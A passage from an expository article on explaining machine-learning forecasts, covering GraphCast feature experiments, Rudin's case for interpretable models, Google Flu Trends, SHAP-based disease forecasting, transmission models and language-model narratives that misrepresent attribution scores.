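The benefit of amplifying convection disappeared because the best amount of amplification differed between storms. For Typhoon Haishen, an α of 1.5 halved the error and an α of 3 more than tripled it. Amplifying vorticity still helped, since an α of 3 improved the forecast for all seven storms. The method with the lowest median error was an old statistical one that needs no knowledge of the network and simply adds GraphCast's average error for the other storms at each hour to the forecast.

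All seven storms were known to have intensified rapidly, which favours any method that deepens them. The errors are also measured against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high. Doubling the excess of a group of convection features reduced the error for four of five further storms in the Southern Hemisphere and increased it for the fifth.

The experiments show that both features can change GraphCast's storms. They provide less evidence of why its storms are too weak. Vorticity activity may be too low inside the network, or amplifying it may compensate for a fault somewhere else, much as adding the average error does.

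### A driver with no meteorological name

GraphCast's designers made its mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid. Points from early rounds have more and longer connections than points from later ones. MacMillan and Ouellette found some features whose activity followed this construction instead of the weather, and called them grid-locked.

Gu and Last tested for this by rotating the weather around the globe, for example by 90° of longitude, and checking whether a feature moved with it. Six features stayed in place at every angle. They then set one of the six to zero during 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020. The global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale flow, rose by 1.50 m, or 19%. Removing another feature that covered a similar area added almost no error. Many other grid-locked features mattered less, especially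 those that covered few points.

A causal narrative about a GraphCast forecast would mention warm water, low pressure or moist air, but it would have no term for this feature. An account in only physical terms could therefore get every meteorological detail right and still omit a real driver of the forecast.

The omission probably matters little to a reader who wants to know why GraphCast forecasts a hurricane this week and did not last week, because the grid-locked feature is active at the same points whatever the weather. It matters more to an engineer who wants to know where the network might fail. The 19% may overstate the feature's ordinary role, because setting the feature to zero puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

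Nobody has yet established what the feature does. Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features may carry local information to distant parts of the globe. In a first test, they removed one such feature while amplifying vorticity, and the effects of the amplification barely changed.

### The argument for readable models

This work has taken a second network, several kinds of control and a great many reruns, and it has explained a handful of features out of 4,096. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people making high-stakes decisions should avoid the problem altogether. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues from five premises:

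1. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age, a readable model can usually be as accurate as an opaque one.
2. A post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.
3. An explanation can reproduce the model's outputs while using different inputs.
4. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
5. With an opaque model, people find it harder to take account of facts the model lacks and to notice mistakes in the data.

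Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. This is the third premise and the same problem as the two rain gauges, because an outsider can predict the output from an input that the program ignores.

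For the fourth premise, she shows a photograph of a dog and a map of the pixels that led an image network to classify it as a "Siberian husky". The map for the label "transverse flute" looks much the same. Both maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

COMPAS also illustrates the fifth premise. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know about this omission.

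The second premise is too broad. It fits methods such as LIME, which explain a model by building a simpler imitation of it. A gradient instead measures one property of the model itself, its sensitivity to its inputs, and can do so exactly. Rudin's fourth premise is the stronger objection to gradients, because even an exact sensitivity doesn't show how the network arrived at its forecast.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Both proposals depend on the first premise.

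### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the researchers read the results, found errors in the data and tried again, which is easier with a readable model. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones.

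She also cites a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, the program found three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predict arrests about as well as COMPAS. The result is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about complex models. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself says its formula would probably be readable if published.

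Medicine provides a better test. Caruana and colleagues' readable model of pneumonia deaths was slightly more accurate than a random forest. It used patient records, each containing a few dozen meaningful facts. Many disease forecasts use similar data, such as recent case counts, rainfall and temperature, so readable models could plausibly match opaque ones there too. But forecasters may have only ten or twenty past seasons to learn from, and the next season may be unlike any of them. Rudin's milder proposal would be useful here because it would require forecasters to compare the two kinds of model for each disease.

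The premise does not currently hold in global weather forecasting, where no model simple enough to read comes near the accuracy of the best neural networks. The inputs are maps with millions of values, more like photographs than patient records. Traditional simulations are easier to understand in parts, but not as a whole. Tempest and colleagues note that neural models have overtaken even ECMWF's high-resolution simulation in forecast skill. Rudin's rule would therefore permit neural models here, since it forbids an opaque model only where a readable one is as good.

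Narrower weather problems may be different. Adding the average past error, which is as readable as a correction can be, gave the lowest median error for central pressure in the seven storms Gu and Last studied.

Secrecy is a separate problem that readable methods alone would not solve. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter. Rudin reports that the estimates described the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could tell that the estimates were wrong by comparing them with other sources, but because the model was proprietary, they could not find out why.

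Nor does readability make a model true of the world, as the pneumonia model's asthma term showed.

### Explanations as idealised models

Some philosophers reject the inference, in arguments like Rudin's, that an imperfect explanation is useless. Many scientific models are false in known ways. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but a student who learns the law still comes to understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

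On this view, a simple explanation of a neural network can work in the same way. It is small enough for a person to grasp, and a score of zero means that an input made no important difference. It also picks out the pattern that matters to the reader from thousands of others in the network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that approximate explanations can provide real insight if their users acknowledge the approximation and test it.

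The wavy dengue model from the last section, a straight line with a small ripple, supports this reply. "Ten more cases per degree" is off by at most one case over any number of degrees. For planning, it is a better explanation than the exact gradient, which has the wrong sign at some temperatures.

One weakness of the comparison is that physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, for example at very high pressure, and how large the error will be, whereas someone explaining a real network seldom knows this about their explanation. The dengue explanation is safe only because the formula is available to check. In the earlier model, forecast hospital admissions peak at 30 °C, so a straight line fitted around 25 °C would slope the wrong way at 35 °C, and a reader could not tell this from the line alone.

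*SIDEs* (2024) turns this into a test of whether an explanation method has the norms that make idealisation work in the natural sciences, including an understanding of the model's limits and of where its use is appropriate. It applies the test to feature-importance methods and to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output, and concludes that they often fail. Knoks and Raleigh (2025), in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*, are also sceptical of the defence. In earlier work, they asked when an explanation is a valuable simplification and when it is an over-simplification.

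That seems the right question, and it has to be answered case by case. The defence shows that an approximate explanation could help someone understand a model, but not that a given attribution map does. To establish that, someone has to change the inputs, rerun the model and see how far the explanation holds. Even a successful idealisation describes only the model, so Oh and Jin's argument still applies to it.

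### Parts with a known job

Between a fully readable model and a fully opaque one, there are networks in which some parts have a known job. O’Loughlin and colleagues recommend them for climate science, on the basis of three kinds of understanding:

- **Instrumental understanding** is knowing how well a model performs on a test.
- **Statistical understanding** is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs. Attribution methods provide this kind.
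- **Component-level understanding** is knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or a failure.

Climate modellers have long sought the third kind. In the 1990s, several simulations implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction in the Southern Hemisphere. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the simulated clouds were causing the error. When they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observations and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed towards the pole, as it should. This showed modellers that they needed to improve how they simulated clouds' effect on radiation.

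O'Loughlin and colleagues describe three neural networks that researchers have understood in a similar way. In the first case, Beucler and colleagues added layers that force a network simulating convection to conserve energy and water. They compared it with an unconstrained network and with one that was only penalised during training for breaking the conservation laws. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the training climate. In a climate 4 °C warmer, it was the least accurate of the three, and its violations of the laws grew several hundredfold.

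Building in the physics made the network less accurate under familiar conditions but more accurate under unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar data alone would have favoured the wrong network for a warming world. But the penalised network also did well in the warmer climate, so the improvement did not require a readable part. The special layers add a guarantee, with a known source, that the network will obey the physical laws.

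The second example is a weather network that became unstable when it forecast more than about ten days ahead. Its developers traced the fault to the Fourier transform, a mathematical step that treats the globe as a flat map whose opposite edges join, an assumption that fails badly at the poles. They substituted a version designed for a sphere, and the network then ran stably for up to a year. Baño-Medina and colleagues later used the resulting model, SFNO, to study the storm Xynthia. An attribution map would have helped little with this fault, because it lay in the network's geometry and not in its use of any particular input.

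The third is an image generator in which Bau and colleagues found groups of neurons that draw particular objects. Increasing the activation of one group produced more or bigger trees without changing the rest of the picture. This case is the closest to the work on GraphCast because no one designed those neurons to draw trees, and a sparse autoencoder is also used to look for parts with a recognisable function after training.

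The repair of SFNO sets a standard for that work. Its developers identified a faulty part, replaced it, and got a network that was stable in general. Gu and Last's convection feature did not meet it, because the right adjustment differed from storm to storm. Their vorticity feature came closer, but the evidence comes from only seven storms, all of the same kind.

Understanding a model's components is also not enough to explain a particular forecast. The parts of a large model interact, so describing what each one does separately doesn't fully describe the model's behaviour. Knowing that a layer conserves energy is a reason to trust a network in general, but it doesn't explain why the network predicts that a particular hurricane will turn north on Thursday.

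## Explanations of disease forecasts

Google Flu Trends was simple enough for anyone to follow. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate the level of influenza in the United States a week or more before the official figures came out. Its only input, Q, was the share of Google searches that matched one of 45 phrases. Its output, P, was the share of visits to doctors that were for flu-like illness:

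log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × log[Q / (1 − Q)]

Google fitted the constants a and b to past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The estimate rose when people typed those phrases more often, so nobody needed SHAP to find out what drove it.

### Searches that moved with the season

To choose the phrases, a program compared 50 million common searches with several years of CDC data and ranked them by how closely they had risen and fallen with flu-like illness. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, the paper that introduced the method, reports that the top 100 included "high school basketball" and that accuracy dropped steeply once the researchers added the 81st phrase, "oscar nominations". Basketball and the Oscars are unrelated to influenza but happen at the same time of year. The top 45 phrases gave the best fit, and the paper describes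 them as apparently related to flu-like illness.

They were related to it, but often loosely. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, compared the original model with the version that replaced it in September 2009. The main types of search were:

| Type of search | Example | Share of searches, 2008 model | Share of searches, 2009 model |
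|---|---|---|---|
| Complications of influenza | "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) | 42% | 6% |
| Related diseases | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotics | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Cold and flu remedies | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Specific symptoms | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |

In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza caused a pandemic, and the original model hardly responded. During the first wave, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.29 with the CDC's figures. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the illness throughout the pandemic, but there were too few searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia to match it. The model was fitted to the searches that accompany winter epidemics, and Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they catch influenza at other times of year.

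Google's engineers retrained the model on data that included the first wave. Its search phrases then looked much more sensible, since 72% contained the word "flu", compared with 14% before. But the retrained model overestimated flu instead of underestimating it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that it put the peak of the 2012–13 season at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with a true figure of 6.1%.

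*The Parable of Google Flu*, a critique from 2014, reports that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It identifies changes to Google's search engine as a likely cause. In 2011, for example, Google began suggesting related searches, which could lead someone who had looked up influenza to look up treatments as well, raising the estimate even if no more people had the flu.

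Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but the search data were still useful. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of data, which cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Adding the corrected estimates to the CDC's provisional figures improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two regions. A hospital manager could have used these forecasts to plan staffing, but discouraging people from searching for pneumonia would not have prevented influenza.

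### A ranking that looks right

Many researchers now train a complex model on outbreak data, rank its inputs by SHAP, and check the ranking against what epidemiologists already know. *An explainable GeoAI approach for the multimodal analysis of urban human dynamics* (Hanny, Arifi and colleagues, 2025) lists studies of this kind on dengue outbreaks, the spread of COVID-19 and deaths from it. In one study of intensive care, SHAP and LIME identified the same risk factors as medical experts.

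A recent example comes from Anhui, a province in eastern China. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting*, trained three models on weekly data from 2015 to 2024. ARIMA extrapolates from recent values, Prophet fits a trend and a seasonal cycle, and XGBoost is a tree-based model. They combined the three as a weighted sum and tested it on the 2024–25 season, where it accounted for 94% of the variation in cases. These were its most important inputs:

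| Input | Average size of its contribution (cases) |
|---|---|
| Cases in the previous week | 263 |
| Share of tests positive for influenza A | 141 |
| Share positive for H3N2, a type of influenza A | 71 |
| Share positive for influenza B | 48 |
| Average maximum temperature | 28 |
| Wind speed | 26 |

Zhu and colleagues call these results "epidemiologically plausible" and say the findings increase confidence in the model's internal logic. They add that when such a model links cold weather and more positive tests to rising cases, officials can more easily justify a winter prevention campaign or vaccination outreach.

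The ranking may well be faithful, but its plausibility is weak evidence of that, because almost any likely ranking would have looked plausible. For example, a ranking with temperature first would have seemed reasonable because influenza is a winter disease. The search phrases used in Google Flu Trends had passed a similar plausibility check.

The fitted weights in the Anhui article also rule out one of its plausible explanations, that ARIMA's linear extrapolation may have helped to offset some of XGBoost's more extreme predictions. The weights were 0 for ARIMA, 0.405 for Prophet and 0.952 for XGBoost, so ARIMA contributed nothing to the combined forecast, as the article effectively acknowledges elsewhere.

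Averaging also removes information. The figures in the table ignore signs, so a reader needs a separate plot to see whether cold raises or lowers the forecast. They also don't explain any particular forecast. For example, the combined model predicted 1,162 cases for each of the six weeks from late May 2025. This was a reasonable forecast, since the actual counts ran from 908 to 1,247, but an average over all weeks can't explain why the model predicted no change.

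The ranking omits the largest intervention in the data. From 2020 to 2022, measures against COVID-19 kept influenza near zero for long periods. Zhu and colleagues kept those years in the training data but gave the model no input for masks, closures or distancing. The model could predict few cases next week from the low count last week, and SHAP would correctly attribute the forecast to that count. An official could not learn from the scores what had suppressed influenza.

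Since last week's count matters so much, it would help to know how accurate a forecast that simply repeats it would be. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, ask modellers to compare their forecasts with simple benchmarks like this. The Anhui comparison includes ARIMA, which did very badly, but not a forecast that repeats last week's count.

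### Causes hidden in last week's cases

A ranking can mislead officials even when the model has learned the true causes. Suppose a town normally has 100 cases a week, and every week of cold weather adds 50 to the previous week's total. A model learns this rule exactly:

forecast = last week's cases + 50 × cold

Here cold is 1 in a cold week and 0 otherwise. After nine cold weeks the town has 550 cases, and the model correctly predicts 600 for the tenth. That is 500 more than in the baseline, which has 100 cases and no cold. Integrated gradients and SHAP both attribute 450 of these extra cases to last week's count and 50 to cold.

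Yet cold weather caused all 500. The nine earlier cold weeks acted through last week's count, so the scores attribute their effect to that count. The scores are faithful, and this model has no confounding to correct, unlike the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. But they measure only what this week's cold adds, given last week's cases. Someone deciding whether to protect people from the cold all winter needs the total effect.

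The low scores for weather in Anhui could therefore mean that weather matters little, or that its effect was already reflected in last week's count.

Ranking data by how well they predict has a similar effect before anyone trains a model. Hanny and colleagues scored 59 signals from mobile phones and social media by their association with COVID-19 infections in Rio de Janeiro. Posts about COVID-19, tourism and leisure scored up to 0.88, while data on people's movements never exceeded 0.47. People catch the virus when they meet, so movement is closer to the cause, but posts may still be more useful for forecasting.

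### What a transmission model can explain

In a transmission model, last week's cases have a job: infected people infect others. One common version divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed because they have recovered or died. New infections arise at this rate:

new infections per day = β × I × S / N

I is the number of infectious people, S the number still susceptible, and N the whole population. The transmission rate β combines how often people meet with how easily the virus passes between them. If infectious people recover at a rate γ, each of them infects on average

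R = (β / γ) × (S / N)

others, and the outbreak grows while R is above 1. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, R is 3 when everybody is susceptible. The model can explain why an epidemic peaks without any intervention: S falls until R drops below 1. It can also answer questions about interventions, because vaccination lowers S and closing schools lowers β.

Its explanations are only as good as the values of those parameters, and case counts may not determine them. Suppose R is 1.5 in a city. There are at least two ways to get there:

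| | Half the city is immune | Contacts have halved |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| S / N | 0.5 | 1 |
| R now | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| R if contacts return to normal | 1.5 | 3 |

Both versions predict the same number of cases until enough people have been infected for S / N to change noticeably, so the fit to past cases could not show which is true. An official about to lift restrictions needs to know, and a survey of antibodies in people's blood could settle it.

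β also absorbs whatever the modeller has left out. If it can take a new value every week, the model can fit almost any curve, and "cases fell because transmission fell" does little more than restate the data. To say why transmission fell, the modeller has to divide β into parts.

### Policy as a term in the equation

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, do this with a product of four terms:

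β at time t = β₀ × m_policy × m_media × m_compliance

β₀ is the rate with no restrictions and no change in behaviour. Each of the other terms has the form 1 − ρx, where x is the strength of an influence from 0 to 1 and ρ is the largest reduction it can cause. Using the study's default settings, β₀ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5 for policy and 0.4 for compliance. A fairly strict policy (x = 0.8) then multiplies transmission by 0.6, and moderate compliance (x = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.8. With no media effect, β is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144.

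A language model's only role in the forecast is to read official announcements and news and record each event's date, type and strength. On 50 documents about COVID-19 policy, its F1 score for detecting events was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the best rule-based program. Using the language model's records instead of a person's increased the forecast error by 14%.

Compliance is harder to estimate because nobody observes it. A small neural network estimates it from case counts, under the constraints that people become more careful as risk rises and that their behavior changes gradually.

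Wang and colleagues trained the model only on mild measures, then tested its forecasts on a sudden lockdown. The model's error rose by 53%, while that of a purely data-driven network rose by 1,142%. The network had no explicit representation of policy, so a fairer comparison is with an ordinary transmission model that included a step for the lockdown. That model's error rose by 120%.

They then tested the explanations, which few studies of disease forecasting can do. They used a different kind of model, which simulates individual people, to create 27 artificial epidemics in which they knew the intervention's true effect. SL-BiLEM's estimate was within 15% of the true effect every time, which is much better evidence than a plausible ranking. This shows that the method can recover an effect when the simulated world resembles its assumptions, including the assumption that the policy was recorded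 correctly.

Data from real outbreaks may not contain enough information to determine what would have happened without a quarantine. One of the study's datasets covers two weeks on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, which was under quarantine at a strictness of 0.8 from the first day of the data. Ignoring compliance, if β₀ is 0.3 and quarantine can halve transmission (ρ = 0.5), then β is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If β₀ is 0.225 and ρ is 0.25, β is 0.225 × 0.8, which is also 0.18. The two versions fit the ship's records equally well but give different predictions for the outbreak without a quarantine.

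The modeller sets ρ for policy, using outside knowledge of how much such measures can achieve, rather than fitting it in training. Part of the explanation is therefore put in by hand, as Oh and Jin point out about models with built-in causal structure. The choice of β₀ also matters. When Wang and colleagues varied it by 20% either way, some estimated effects changed by as much as 113.8%, though the order of the policies from best to worst stayed the same in 95% of runs. An official could therefore trust the finding that earlier is better more than a specific number of cases prevented.

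### A recorded reason for each forecast

Language models have a larger part in a system for hand, foot and mouth disease, a viral infection that mostly affects young children. Chae, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents*, divide the work into three steps:

1. A language model, the interpreter, reads the school calendar, weather, surveillance reports, clinical guidance and recent case trends. It returns a score from −1 (conditions will reduce transmission) to +1 (conditions will increase it), a confidence level and short notes. It may not predict a number of cases.
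2. A second language model, the generator, receives these along with the full history of cases. It predicts next week's average number of cases and how uncertain that is.
3. A fixed formula turns the prediction into a range.

The system was about as accurate as conventional methods. In Hong Kong, the best version's average error over 90 weeks was 3.49 cases, the same as Prophet's and XGBoost's, but its 90% ranges contained the actual count 88% of the time, compared with 40% for Prophet and 34% for XGBoost. In Lishui, China, the best version's error was 4.12 cases, which is large for a city that averaged 5.3 cases a week.

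The relevant claim is that people can audit each forecast because it comes with a recorded score and reasons. Tests that removed parts of the system show that the score influences the result. The error in Lishui rose from 4.12 to 4.62 without the interpreter, and to 6.70 with the interpreter but without the school calendar.

Chae and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign of how much school contact matters to the disease. The first result makes this doubtful, because removing the interpreter also removes the school calendar, but doing so harmed the forecasts much less. More likely, the interpreter produced misleading scores without its main evidence, and the generator relied on them. If so, the score does affect the forecast, but the experiment is stronger evidence about the system than about the role of school contact.

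The score doesn't determine the forecast, however. On 8 July 2024, as the summer break began, the team compared three language models:

| Language model | Recorded score | Forecast (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.4 | 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.4 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.6 | 46 |

The actual count was 25. Two models recorded the same score, but their forecasts differed by 13 cases, and the model with the most negative score did not make the lowest forecast. Chae and colleagues attribute the differences to how strong and how early an effect each model predicted from the school break. The notes include the timing, so it may explain part of the gap. But the generator is also a language model, instructed to favour the recent trend when the evidence conflicts, and how it interpreted the case history could explain the rest.

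SL-BiLEM calculates its forecast from the recorded values, so anyone can change a recorded strictness from 0.8 to 0.4, redo the multiplication and see how the forecast changes. In the hand, foot and mouth system, the recorded score influences the forecast but doesn't fully determine it. The team could measure that influence by keeping the history and notes fixed, changing the score from −0.4 to +0.4, and rerunning the generator. Alternatively, they could replace the generator with a formula, though this might make the forecasts less accurate. Neither design explains why the language model chose −0.4 or 0.8, and Chae and colleagues describe their score as "directional rather than causal".

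Both systems record more than a language model does when it forecasts directly from the numbers. *EpiLLM* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, which predicted COVID-19 cases in four European countries more accurately than 14 other methods. Its evidence of explainability is a plot of learned weights that increase towards the most recent day. The plot shows only that recent data matter most, which was also the top result in the Anhui ranking.

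### When people respond to the forecast

Unlike a storm, an epidemic can change because people expect it. They may stay at home, which reduces transmission, but as cases fall they become less cautious and transmission can rise again. This is why an association that held for years can fail within weeks. For example, Americans' searches for influenza during 2020–21 continued to follow media coverage of it but became less closely linked to flu-like illness, according to *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*.

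The feedback also makes it harder to estimate a policy's effect. To estimate what would have happened without a lockdown, SL-BiLEM's published algorithm removes the policy term and reruns the epidemic, but it reuses the compliance it inferred from the real one. In the earlier example, removing the policy raises β from 0.144 to 0.24. But without a lockdown there would have been more cases, and fear might have raised compliance to its maximum, in which case β would have been only 0.18. The absence of official rules might also have made people less careful. Recalculating compliance as the simulated epidemic unfolds would account for both effects, and the article's description of the method permits this. Otherwise, the estimate may attribute to the lockdown some reduction in infections that people would have achieved on their own.

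A published forecast can itself become one of the causes. Suppose a city will have 1,000 cases next week if nobody reacts, and every 100 cases in the official forecast persuade people to take precautions that prevent 5% of them. If F is the forecast, then:

actual cases = 1,000 × (1 − 0.0005 × F)

The health department forecasts 1,000 cases, and 500 people fall ill. The forecast looks like a false alarm, although 1,000 people would have fallen ill if the city had ignored it. If the department wants to be accurate, it can publish a forecast that matches the number of cases after people have responded to it. Setting actual cases equal to the forecast, F, gives 667. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but 167 more people would fall ill than if the department had published 1,000.

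These figures are invented, and the effect is difficult to measure in a real epidemic because news, official measures and case counts all change at the same time as the forecast. Even so, the example shows that a good explanation has to include the public's reaction. "Cases will reach 667 because the virus is spreading" omits that reaction, without which there would be 1,000 cases. A forecaster's record can also be a poor guide to whether the causal explanation was right, since the department that published 1,000 understood the outbreak perfectly and its forecast was still off by half.

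Pollett and colleagues distinguish a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a projection, which describes what would happen under stated conditions. They ask forecasters to state and justify any assumptions they make about present and future interventions. For this city, the department could publish estimates of 1,000 cases if people carry on as usual and 500 if they take the precautions that a warning of 1,000 would prompt.

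## Stories written from attribution scores

The language model that wrote the mayor's dengue story had no part in making the forecast and was given only a table of attribution scores. Researchers now build systems that produce such stories automatically. A forecasting model makes a prediction, a program such as SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, and a language model turns the scores and a description of the data into a few sentences.

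### From scores to a story in Dammam

*Explainable machine learning framework for foodborne disease outbreak prediction in Eastern Province* (Al-Ansary, Berekaa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for food poisoning in Saudi Arabia. A tree-based model predicts whether a reported event is an outbreak, which the team defines as more than seven cases. Its inputs include the patients' symptoms and sex, the suspected food and the patients' time in hospital. For one outbreak, SHAP gave the scores below. A positive score pushes the prediction towards "outbreak".

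| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Hospital stay | +0.782 |
| Fever | +0.077 |
| Hospitalisations | +0.065 |
| Diarrhoea | −0.003 |
| Vomiting | −0.004 |
| Number of male patients | −0.036 |
| Headache | −0.044 |
| Number of female patients | −0.088 |

The language model Mistral then receives the main scores, the city, the prediction, the severity and an estimate of the risk to neighbouring cities. The article's sample explanation, for the city of Dammam, suggests that long hospital stays may have led to the outbreak because patients may have caught infections in hospital. It describes fever as a sign of infection, perhaps with *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter*, and the high rate of hospitalisation as a sign that the outbreak is serious and widespread. The article doesn't say whether the table describes the Dammam outbreak, but the explanation covers the three inputs with positive scores, in order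 of size.

Mistakes can enter at each stage. The scores may misrepresent the model, for the reasons given earlier, or they may accurately describe a model that has learned little. The team had records of only 61 events, 11 of them outbreaks. In repeated tests the model's AUC averaged 0.64, with 95% of the results between 0.20 and 1.00. When the team trained it on four years of data and tested it on the fifth, the average was 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing. Al-Ansary and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, not an early warning system.

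The wording can also lose the rank, sign or size of a score. In the table, the score for hospital stay is about ten times the score for fever, but the explanation doesn't convey this difference. It also omits the number of female patients, which has the second-largest score and lowered the predicted likelihood of an outbreak.

The most serious mistake is that the explanation presents the length of the hospital stay as a possible cause of the outbreak. The score of +0.782 means only that the length of stay pushed the model towards predicting an outbreak. People go to hospital because they are ill, so the stay is an effect of the outbreak, like the late paperwork in the dengue example. The explanation also takes the two bacteria from general knowledge, since the data given to Mistral included no pathogen.

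The account of how the disease might spread has a similar fault. It attributes the risk in nearby Khobar and Dhahran partly to shared food supplies and the movement of people between cities, but the risk estimate uses weights that experts assigned according to how close the cities are. The team had no measurements of travel or food distribution.

Al-Ansary and colleagues did try to restrict what Mistral could write. Its instructions forbid invented numbers and diagnoses, and allow it to recommend only actions from a fixed list, such as tracing the food source, isolating patients and collecting laboratory samples. Another program flags any recommendation that isn't on the list. The researchers also set Mistral's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that its answers would be reproducible.

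These restrictions work fairly well for the advice. The Dammam explanation recommends finding the contaminated food, isolating and monitoring patients, improving hygiene and informing the public, all of which make sense for food poisoning. But the checking program checks only the recommendations, not whether the text matches the scores, so an explanation that gives a false cause can pass. Nothing in the system checks the scores against the model either. An official who believed the explanation might send inspectors to hospital wards before kitchens.

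### What a narrative adds to a list

A plain list of scores would have avoided the hospital theory. Cedro and Martens argue for narratives anyway, citing research on how people read. Connecting words such as "because" and "however" can shorten reading time and improve comprehension and memory, while readers have to work out the connections themselves when continuity breaks. In their loan example, loan size has a score of +0.13 and the applicant's age has −0.12. Readers of a list have to notice for themselves that these nearly cancel out, whereas the writer of a good narrative would tell them.

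They turn their four properties of a narrative into rules that developers can add to any prompt. The rule about continuous structure requires a beginning, a middle and an end. That requirement alone can misrepresent the model, because attribution scores have no order in time. The loan narrative describes a model that "starts by looking at" the size of the loan and then turns to the applicant's age. The actual model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many separate decision trees and did not weigh the loan before the age.

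The rule about causes, which asks the writer to identify cause-effect mechanisms, is riskier for forecasts. Cedro and Martens want the mechanisms to clarify why the system made its prediction, and their loan narrative mostly keeps to this: each factor pushes or pulls the model's assessment. With a forecast it is easy to slip from the prediction to the event, because people use the same words for both. Compare two sentences about the dengue table:

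- Heavy rain raised the model's forecast by 60 cases.
- Heavy rain will cause 60 more cases.

If the score is faithful, the first sentence is true relative to the average forecast. The second sentence needs evidence about dengue, which the scores can't provide. A language model given only the scores and told to supply a mechanism has to take one from general knowledge. That mechanism may still be right, as it probably is for rain and mosquitoes.

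Cedro and Martens also propose seven measures of how narrative a text is. The one for causes is

r / (share of words that are cause-effect markers)²

where r measures how quickly the text becomes predictable as sentences accumulate, and a lower result is better. The markers are 19 expressions such as "therefore" and "due to". The measure rewards causal language whether or not the causal claim is true. To show that older measures are easy to fool, Cedro and Martens wrote a passage of nonsense that includes the words "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". It is also full of causal markers, so counting them would not expose it.

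At the other extreme, the program TalkToModel inserts each input's name, rank and sign into a fixed sentence. Its output is repetitive and scores poorly on the measures of narrative quality. But it can't add a cause that isn't among the inputs, such as a hospital infection, and its signs are as reliable as the table they come from.

Explanations are less reliable when the language model writes more freely. Cedro and Martens print several texts that GPT-4.1 wrote about the same loan applicant under different systems for turning scores into prose. In this example, positive scores push towards "bad credit risk", and the credit model's verdict was "good". The table shows which verdict an input favoured, as implied by each text.

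| Input | Score | Correct direction | Explingo, basic prompt | Explingo, narrative rules | XAIstories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loan | +0.13 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Age 22 | −0.12 | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Renting a home | −0.04 | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Length of loan | −0.03 | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

None of the three texts gets all four directions right. The one that followed the narrative rules concludes that the loan's size tipped the prediction towards a higher risk, although the model had classified the applicant as a good risk. The prompts may be partly responsible, since a plus sign is ambiguous without an explanation of which classification it supports. All three texts read smoothly, and a reader without the scores would have no reason to doubt them.

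### How often the words depart from the scores

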